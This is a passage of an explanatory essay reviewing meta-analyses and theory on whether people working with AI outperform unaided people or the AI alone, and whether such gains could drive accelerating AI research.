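# Do People Working with AI Outperform Unaided People, and Do the Gains Keep Growing?

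## What is compared, and why the answer matters

Human-AI collaboration is work that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system do together. A radiologist may read a scan with a program's assessment on the screen, or a programmer may edit code that a language model has drafted. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this kind of work. In *AutoAnalysis*, a review of 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that, on average, people with AI help do better than people without it but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

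Building computers and AI systems is intellectual work, so a tool that makes people better at intellectual work should also make them better at building the next tool. If each new tool helps more than the last, progress could keep accelerating. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, AI that speeds up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and societies would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Whether ordinary teams of people and AI can start such a process is partly an empirical question, and the evidence begins with experiments on single tasks.

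### Three performers and two tests

A study can measure how well a person does a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well the two do it together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review of 106 experiments, defined two tests on these measurements. A team shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it also does better than the AI alone. Some papers call synergy "complementarity".

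Let H be the person's score, A the AI's score and T the team's score. Augmentation requires T > H, and synergy requires T > max(H, A). Since max(H, A) is never smaller than H, a team with synergy always has augmentation. But if the AI alone is better than the person, a team that scores between them has augmentation without synergy.

An invented example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. An auditor marks 100 invoices as sound or faulty, first alone and then with each of three AI systems. Each score is the number of invoices marked correctly.

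| AI system | Auditor alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation (together minus auditor) | Synergy (together minus the better of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 60 | 76 | +6 | +6 |
| Better | 70 | 85 | 79 | +9 | −6 |
| Strong | 70 | 97 | 88 | +18 | −9 |

The auditor's own skill stays the same throughout. As the AI improves, the value of its help triples when judged by augmentation, but under synergy the auditor goes from a useful partner to one whose involvement results in nine fewer correct answers.

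A team can easily end up scoring between its two members. If the auditor accepts the better AI's answer on a randomly chosen half of the invoices and uses her own judgement on the rest, her expected score is 77.5, the average of 70 and 85. That is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone. Changing the proportion moves the score between 70 and 85 but never above 85. Vaccaro and colleagues make the general point that synergy could never occur if a team's performance were a simple average of its members'. To beat the AI, the auditor has to choose which answers to override well enough to correct more errors than she introduces. The better AI makes 15 errors that she could correct, while the strong AI makes only three and gets 97 answers right that she might spoil.

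Real experiments show both patterns. In one described by Vaccaro and colleagues, researchers kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is a large augmentation but still four points below the AI by itself. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy.

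Which test to apply depends on the decision. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the relevant test is augmentation. Augmentation may also be the right test where a rare mistake is very harmful, as in radiology, and a person catches some of those mistakes even while slightly lowering average accuracy. Where full automation is allowed and average performance is what matters, the relevant test is synergy, because without it the better partner working alone would do at least as well as the two together.

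Most experiments can't settle whether there is synergy because the experimenters never tested the AI alone. Of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 included the AI's solo score. So there is far more evidence that AI helps people than about what people add to the AI's performance.

Both tests also require a task that the person and the AI can each attempt alone. Some tasks may be possible only for the two together, and the 2024 review left these out because they have no solo scores to compare. The broader term *amplification* covers them, since it means any increase in what a person can achieve by working with a machine. It is also the older term, and the people who first used it meant more than higher test scores.

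### Where the idea of amplifying intellect came from

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), was the first to develop the idea in detail. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that few people score above 150 on IQ tests and none above 200. He therefore thought that breeding or searching for cleverer people was as misguided as a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. Engines had since solved the problem of strength by giving a workman, whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, the use of a thousand horsepower. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give its user an IQ of a million.

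In Ashby's account, the machine in this analogy would amplify *selection*. The hard part of solving a problem is picking the right answer, since any random process will eventually produce all the possible ones. Ashby considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, and replied that selection can happen in two stages. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them has chosen between two options, which is one bit of selection. The secretary who then finds the number picks it out of a directory of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits, so the first choice has led to a much larger one. In the same way, a designer could specify a goal, such as a limit on unemployment, and leave a machine to search through possible arrangements of the economy until one met it. The person in this scheme sets the goal and has nothing more to do once the machine is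 running.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted the person to stay involved. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers do the routine work in between. He based this partly on a study of himself. In 1957 he kept track of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting other people's measurements into comparable units and plotting graphs. This is weak evidence, as Licklider admitted, but it can be used for a rough calculation. If a computer had done all of that preparation instantly, the remaining 15% would still have taken as long as before, so the work as a whole would have gone a little under seven times faster.

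Licklider predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much more effectively than "man alone", which is a prediction of augmentation. But he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and described symbiosis as an interim stage. He cited a study group's estimate that machines would do little military thinking by themselves before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

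Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned amplification into a research plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. His group at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" because they did not intend to raise anyone's native intelligence. They later accepted it because they concluded that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, made up of a person together with tools, language, methods of work and training. For instance, a faster way to revise text changes how people draft, which changes how complicated an argument they can keep in order.

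The plan's main precept was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to help reach the later ones. Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly for practical reasons, such as the ease of checking whether a program works. The research also needed a lot of programming, so any tool that made programmers better would speed up work on the next tool. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He proposed giving four to six people the job of making themselves more effective at their own job. He expected success to be noticeable without elaborate measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought it would be time for a more scientific approach.

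In *Friendly Teams*, the economist Robin Hanson credits Engelbart's team with pioneering graphical interfaces and networked computing, and with introducing the mouse and videoconferencing in 1968. He raises the case because this small team seemed almost ideally placed to improve its own tools in a rapid burst and leave everyone else behind. No such burst followed, and the inventions spread over decades through other people's products. This suggests that a regenerative design is not enough by itself to produce rapid self-improvement.

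In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described a loop with no people in it. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Good's idea is now called *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. The explosion begins only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Good expected people to build the first one and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He thought the first would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry and would more probably than not arrive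 within the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good's passage but argues that intelligence amplification, in which people work closely with computers, is very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. His reason is that evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so building on a working mind ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then making one. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could by then beat almost all human players, and he wanted to know whether a person could use that strength "to get something even better", which later experiments would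 call synergy.

"Amplification as a route to superintelligence" can mean two things. Vinge had in mind people so closely joined to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman. In the second version, which is nearer to Engelbart's plan, researchers use AI to help build a better AI, use that one to build a better one still, and eventually produce a superintelligent machine that doesn't need them. The argument about feedback in AI research mostly concerns this second route.

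### Four claims that the loop needs

A rapid loop that runs through teams of people and AI depends on four claims:

1. Teams of people and AI outperform unaided people.
2. The gain grows as the AI improves.
3. Gains on single tasks become gains in research output.
4. Faster research improves AI faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Teams could beat unaided people by a margin that stays the same as the AI improves, perhaps because people can read and check only so much of its output, or because the teams were already close to the best possible score. The reason a gain grows also matters. In the auditor's table, the gain grows from 6 points to 18, but in the last row all of it comes from the AI, and the firm would get more correct answers from the AI alone.

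Gains might grow on every measured task and still barely speed up the research those tasks belong to. In Licklider's working day, for example, no matter how much the preparation sped up, the whole would never get more than about seven times faster, because the remaining 15% would take just as long. AI research also includes steps that helping a researcher doesn't directly shorten, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish on a limited supply of computer chips.

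Even a real acceleration of research might fade. Suppose a new AI doubles the pace of AI research, but the next equally large improvement takes three times as much work as the last. That improvement will take one and a half times as long to arrive, and if the pattern continues, progress will slow down even though each generation of AI helps more than the one before. Now suppose the next improvement takes only one and a half times as much work. AI speeds up AI research in both cases, but in the second the wait shrinks to three quarters of the last one and progress accelerates.

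None of the four claims involves synergy, and a loop can start without it. As long as AI cannot do a piece of research by itself, the relevant measure is how much more people achieve with it than without it. Once AI alone does that work better than the team, a laboratory has a reason to remove the people, and the first two claims no longer matter for that work. The last two still matter, but with AI systems in place of the researchers, and the loop becomes the one Good described.

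## What controlled experiments find on average

Hundreds of experiments bear on the first claim, that teams of people and AI outperform unaided people. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools the results of earlier studies, is a good place to start because every experiment in it also tested the AI alone. The reviewers looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, went through 5,126 papers and kept 74, which describe 106 experiments. Many experiments tried several set-ups or scored the work in several ways, so they yielded 370 *effect sizes*, each a measured difference between a team and a baseline, such as the person alone.

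### Measuring gains in standard deviations

The experiments had no common scale. Some counted correctly labelled images, while others measured the error in a predicted house price or rated the quality of a summary. To pool them, the reviewers converted every difference to *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average.) The formula is:

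g = J × (T − B) / s

Here T is the team's average score, B is the baseline's average score, and s is the standard deviation of participants' scores. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants.

Suppose 20 auditors each mark 100 invoices without help, and another 20 do so with the better AI from the earlier example. The first group averages 70 correct answers and the second 79, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The gap is 0.9 standard deviations, and multiplying it by J, which is 0.98 here, gives a g of 0.88.

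By convention, a g of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. But g depends on how much participants differ from one another as well as how much the AI helps them. If the auditors had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, the same nine extra invoices would have given a g of about 1.8. Two experiments with the same g may therefore have found gains of very different practical value.

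### Results from 2020 to 2023

The table shows the main results of the 2024 review. A positive number means the team did better than the baseline. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each average is.

| Effect sizes included | Number | Team against the person alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
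| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. The 0.64 estimate may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone.

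The loss of 0.23 comes from comparing the teams with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When the reviewers compared the teams with the AI alone throughout, the teams came out 0.30 ahead, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. So an employer would not necessarily have gained by replacing every team with the AI, but would have gained by working out whether the person or the AI was better at each task and using only that one. Comparing teams with the better of the two is a slightly demanding standard when their scores are close, because picking the higher of two measured scores also picks up some luck.

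Results also vary widely around the average. Of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive against the better of the person or the AI alone. After allowing for sampling error, the reviewers' figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular team will do worse. Teams are more likely to outperform people alone, but if those effects follow a bell curve, about one in six would still be negative.

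Of the factors that the reviewers examined, who was better alone made the clearest difference. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI, which would fit the bird-image and hotel-review results. (When the person is better alone, the two columns of the table measure the same thing. The estimates differ slightly because each comes from a regression on all 370 effect sizes. When the reviewers analysed those 121 effect sizes separately, both came to 0.39.)

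### Decision tasks and creation tasks

In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as text, an image or code. Teams did worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks (effect size −0.27) and better on creation tasks (0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, the gain on them is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

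Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI than decision tasks do. An illustrator may come up with the idea for an image and let the AI fill in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the answers.

Another possible explanation is that AI systems in those years were bad at open-ended work. Teams outperformed people alone by similar amounts on creation tasks (0.52) and decision tasks (0.65), but they beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks and only 0.22 on decision tasks. If the AI was usually the weaker partner in creation, the difference between task types may partly reflect which partner was stronger. The reviewers analysed each factor in a separate regression, so their results can't separate these explanations. Among decision tasks, teams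 did worse than the better partner on yes-or-no questions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), but about as well when choosing among several categories (0.11, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.39).

Scores for individual pieces of work also don't measure how similar the pieces are to one another. When many writers use the same AI tools, each might produce a better story while the stories as a whole become more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that work people create with AI is slightly but statistically significantly less varied in meaning.

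### What the sample leaves out

The 2024 review covers only tasks for which solo performance was also scored, so its averages would leave out a collaboration that solved the kind of seemingly insoluble problem Engelbart had in mind.

Divided labour is almost absent too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance:

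- Physical therapists looked at an analysis of a patient and corrected the AI's view of particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their input.
- An AI that classified images also estimated how well a person would do on each one. It kept the images on which it was more confident in itself and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
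- An AI summarised a post and a person edited the summary. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's unedited summaries (4.7) but worse than what people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Across these three experiments, people working with AI outperformed the better partner by 0.22 on average, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss. The first two results are promising, and in both, a person contributed something specific that the AI lacked. The third shows that dividing a job can also give part of it to the worse performer.

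All 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online settings, and 332 of them from experiments with a single session, so they are weak evidence about people who have used a tool at work for months. Sixty-five of the effect sizes come from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which the researchers simulate the AI. The search for studies ended in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the experiments did not use the kind of AI that people now use to write, program or do research.

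### Newer experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro thought newer systems might do better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the 2024 review, she argued that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems because people can draft, edit and rework material with it. *AutoAnalysis*, a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, offers a test because it covers only generative AI. It shares almost no studies with the 2024 review.

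The new averages look much like the old ones. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), compared with 0.64 in the earlier review. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23. The intervals overlap in both cases, so these results don't show that collaboration has become more or less useful. The sample for the second comparison is still small, at 54 experiments, and eight of those are outliers. Without them, the average loss shrinks to 0.20.

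AI agents did most of the work for this meta-analysis, including finding papers, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They also ran an auditing agent built on a different company's model. Its decisions matched 90% of the original decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose figures it checked. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small, and different models can make the same mistakes. A larger concern about the meta-analysis's result is that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

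Dividing the work between people and AI looks better here than it did in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams whose members handled different parts of a task had larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and compared better with the stronger partner alone (p = 0.031) than other teams did. But they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments to test.

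*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about synergy. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform it. The models' help improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26–36%. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving. This review is only partly independent of *AutoAnalysis*, which drew on its list of studies.

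### Whether people had a chance to learn

Explanations didn't seem to help in the 2024 review, although many researchers had hoped that people would use AI advice better if they could see the reasons for it. Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included *outcome feedback*, which means telling participants the right answers, usually after each case but in a few conditions after every 30. Someone who never finds out which answers were right has no good way to tell when the AI is reliable, and a plausible explanation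 may make a wrong answer more convincing.

To see whether feedback mattered, they fitted many statistical models to the 370 effect sizes. Some models allowed for an effect of feedback or for publication bias, and others did not. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the models that accounted for the data better. The results below compare teams with the better of the two partners. A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the models' assumptions hold.

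| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the loss of 0.31 when people saw explanations but never learned the right answers. The gain of 0.30 when they had both explanations and the right answers is much less certain, and its interval includes zero. Among conditions with explanations, the estimated difference between having this feedback and not having it is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability of being positive. Among conditions without explanations, there is no discernible difference.

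This is a correlation across studies, and Berger and colleagues say it doesn't establish cause. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the experiments being compared also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Suppose researchers who give feedback also tend to choose tasks on which people are about as good as the AI. Their teams would then show more synergy even if the feedback did nothing.

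The risk is greater because only four of the ten papers with feedback also used explanations, according to the list in Berger and colleagues' supplement. Their tasks were predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, classifying reviews of beer and Amazon products, answering law-school admission questions, and labelling images. Anything else these four papers had in common could have caused the gain. The researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for each factor from the 2024 review in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 models. That makes several simple alternatives less likely, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

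Three studies that published their data case by case provide somewhat more direct evidence. Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had informative signals to learn from. This learning would reduce losses, but it can't produce synergy unless people also learn when to overrule the AI.

Even if feedback works, people may not get it outside the laboratory. It has to be accurate and reasonably prompt, and in many jobs people learn the right answer late or never. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, who led the re-analysis with Julian Berger, notes that chatbots could make personalised explanations easier to provide. But a chatbot's answers may be wrong, so they aren't independent feedback. Herzog also warns that delegating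 mental work to AI could interfere with learning or cause people to lose skills.

### What the averages predict about stronger AI

The simplest prediction from these experiments is that a stronger AI will help people more but be harder for a team to beat. In the 2024 review, the gain over people alone was 0.40 on tasks where the person was better and 0.74 on tasks where the AI was better. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found a large gain over people when the AI alone was stronger, but not when the person was (p = 0.007). As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks. If the pattern holds, augmentation will grow and synergy will turn into a loss.

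However, this prediction relies on comparing different tasks and different people. A better test would give similar people similar problems and change only the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) comes closer by estimating how much each of two language models helps, after adjusting for the difficulty of the problem and the person's ability. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, raised performance by 16 percentage points on average, and the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them than when the models worked alone. People working with GPT-4o also outscored GPT-4o alone, so a stronger AI doesn't always mean a loss of synergy. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026, and two models are too few to show whether the gain keeps growing at the same rate or levels off.

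Trends over time are even harder to interpret. In the 2024 review, the average gain over people alone was 0.64 in 2020, 0.60 in 2021, 0.58 in 2022 and 0.81 in 2023, with overlapping intervals. The later figure for generative AI is 0.53. The gain shows no clear rise, although AI improved enormously over this period. But researchers tend to choose tasks that leave room for improvement, and they may switch to harder tasks as AI gets better, so the average could stay flat even if better AI helps people more. There is some evidence of such a shift. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, teams went from 0.56 below in 2020 to 0.11 above in 2023. Compared with the AI alone, they went from 0.21 below to 0.67 above. Perhaps people became much better at working with AI, but it seems at least as likely that later experiments used tasks on which the AI was weaker.

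On any fixed test, the gain must eventually stop growing. An auditor who marks 70 of 100 invoices correctly can gain at most 30 more, however good the AI becomes. Larger gains would have to come from harder work, where an unaided person achieves little or nothing. The usual experiment can hardly detect such gains, because it uses a few dozen short cases that people can also do alone.

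## Why a team can do worse than the machine alone

Whether a team outperforms both of its members depends on which cases each of them gets wrong and on how the team settles on a final answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition for synergy in terms of error. Let L_H, L_AI and L_T be the average errors of the person, the AI and the team on the same set of cases. Synergy requires:

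L_T < min(L_H, L_AI)

On a task with right and wrong answers, this is equivalent to the earlier test, T > max(H, A), because the error rate is one minus the accuracy. Comparing errors also works for tasks such as pricing a house, where one wrong answer can be closer than another.

### Averaging accuracies and choosing answers

As we saw with the auditor's invoices, a team can't meet this condition if its accuracy is only an average of its members' accuracies. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) points out that a team that settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets exactly this average, even if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

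A team can do better than either of its members by choosing between their answers case by case. If it always picks one of the two answers, its choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. In those cases, to beat the AI, the team has to override more of the AI's wrong answers than its right ones. To beat the person, it has to replace more of the person's wrong answers than right ones with the AI's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided the team never rejects an answer on which the person and the AI agree. If the AI alone is better than the person alone, the first condition is enough.

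### How much room the birds and the hotel reviews left

The earlier experiment with bird photographs and hotel reviews shows how much depends on these choices. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 25 people in each condition labeled 30 items each. On the birds, the team scored 90%, compared with 81% for the person alone and 73% for the AI alone. On the hotel reviews, the team scored 69%, which was better than the person alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%).

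Suppose that the errors were independent, meaning that the AI was no more likely to be wrong about an item when the person was wrong about it. Multiplying the accuracies and error rates then gives the share of items in each group:

| | Birds | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59% | 40% |
| Only the person right | 22% | 15% |
| Only the AI right | 14% | 33% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 12% |

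A team that chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. So even the hotel-review team could have scored up to 15 points higher than the AI alone.

To reach 90% accuracy, the bird team must have chosen correctly on about 86% of the items where only one partner was right. Always siding with the person would have been right on 61% of those items. The hotel-review team chose correctly on about 60% of such items, which is better than chance but worse than the 69% it would have got right by always siding with the AI.

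In practice, errors are rarely independent. A blurred photograph is hard for everyone. *Error correlation* measures how far the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. With error rates e_H and e_AI and correlation ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

e_H × e_AI + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_AI(1 − e_AI))

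A perfect chooser gets everything else right, so the ceiling falls as the correlation rises:

| Error correlation | Ceiling for birds | Ceiling for hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 75% |
| Highest possible (0.80 and 0.67) | 81% | 73% |

In the last row, the weaker partner is wrong every time the better one is, so has nothing to contribute. The correlation can't reach 1 because the partners' error rates differ.

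The published averages aren't enough to calculate the actual correlation, but if it were above about 0.28, people who only chose between their own answer and the AI's could not have reached the bird team's 90%. Either the participants and the AI made quite different mistakes, or some participants looked again after seeing the AI's suggestion and found an answer that neither had at first. The averages are accurate to within two or three points at best. Participants also heard that the AI was 90% accurate, although a third of their items came from groups on which it did much worse, so they may have trusted it too much.

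A perfect chooser is a generous standard, since real people don't know which answer is right. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a more realistic ceiling in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, the person and the AI each have evidence for one of two answers, the strength of that evidence follows a bell curve, and a rational person adds the two sets of evidence together. If the evidence is independent, their formulas imply that a person with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%, as with the hotel reviews, could reach only 73.4% together, so even ideal use of the person's judgement would have added almost nothing. For the birds, the model gives a ceiling of 86%, which the real team exceeded. Perhaps people either recognise a species or don't, and so have a better sense of when to trust themselves than a bell curve would suggest.

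### What the theorems rule out

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how similar people and machines are in practice. They had 145 people and five neural networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks or one of each. The underlying confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. The table above doesn't apply to these figures because it uses correlations between errors. A person could therefore gain more from a machine than from a second person, even if the machine was slightly less accurate than that second person.

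Steyvers and colleagues also derived when a mixed pair of one person and one machine will beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, assuming that scores follow bell curves and that people are statistically interchangeable. The person and the machine must be similarly accurate. The gap in accuracy can be larger when their correlation is lower, but a large enough gap rules out a gain even at zero correlation. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs scored 64% when the model used only their answers, and 75% when it also used both partners' confidence and the mistakes each tended to make with each category.

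*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues, who divided cases into types. They assumed that the team's error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. Synergy is then impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, or if each partner's error rate is the same across types.

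Suppose half of an auditor's invoices are handwritten and half are printed. She is wrong on 10% of the handwritten ones and 50% of the printed ones, while the AI is wrong on 30% and 10%. The AI is better overall, with 20% errors to her 30%. If the team's error rate is halfway between theirs on each type, it will average 25%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the team's error rate on each type is three quarters of the way from the worse partner's to the better partner's, it will average 17.5%. That is synergy, because the team does better than either partner alone. To achieve this, the team only needs to know who is better at each type of invoice. But if the AI improves until it is also better at handwritten invoices, the team can no longer beat it this way.

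Knowing how confident each partner is doesn't guarantee a good choice between them. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered partners whose probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 60% of the invoices the auditor considers 60% likely to be faulty really are faulty. A fixed rule turns the partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, without any information about how their errors are related. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate partner. They proved that even this weak requirement forces a rule to follow essentially the same partner every time, except that it can defer to the other partner when that partner is completely certain.

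Suppose an AI considers each of 60 invoices 80% likely to be faulty, and 48 of them are. The auditor disagrees about only 12, with 60% confidence, and those 12 happen to be the AI's mistakes. A rule that follows the more confident partner will get all 12 wrong. Both partners can still be calibrated, as long as the auditor is wrong about eight other invoices on which she is equally confident. In a different batch, the AI might have been right about all 12 disputed invoices, with the same stated probabilities.

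The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that teams usually fail. In practice, it means that a team needs either independent errors or a record of who was right when the partners disagreed. Outcome feedback provides that record, which may be why feedback appeared to help in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. The exception also suggests a cautious way to divide the work, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other corrects only obvious errors.

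Guo and colleagues derived a threshold for error correlation above which no rule that combines two partners' answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. Their analysis covers yes-or-no questions and again assumes bell-curve evidence. The threshold is about 0.5 if both partners are equally accurate and barely better than chance. Across 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, predicted and observed team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

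However, the exact bounds don't seem to hold. For two partners who guess at random, Guo and colleagues' formula for the largest possible gain implies a team accuracy of 75%, but no rule for combining random guesses can be right more than 50% of the time. The threshold also conflicts with a proof by Kong and colleagues. In their very similar model, a rational person with AI help always does better than either partner alone, unless one partner's evidence includes all of the other's. The weaker claim, that correlated errors leave less to gain, still holds.

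These results all concern combining answers that already exist. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude discussion in which a person and an AI arrive at an answer that neither had before. Ferrario proves that a team which only selects between its members' answers can never beat the perfect chooser, but a team that produces new answers sometimes can. When the answers are numbers, averaging them may be enough. If a house is worth $200,000 and the two estimates are $180,000 and $230,000, the average of $205,000 is closer than either. People may also reconsider their answers. In one set of medical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors ended up with the right answer in 245 of the 1,371 cases that both they and the AI had first got wrong. They also ended up with the wrong answer in 173 of the 6,637 cases that both had first got right.

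### Relying on the AI too much or too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Either can make a team score lower than the AI or the person would alone, and a warning that reduces one may increase the other.

The medical data give some idea of which is more common, at least among experts. Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Three of the studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI alone was better than the doctors, and adding up the published counts shows how they used it:

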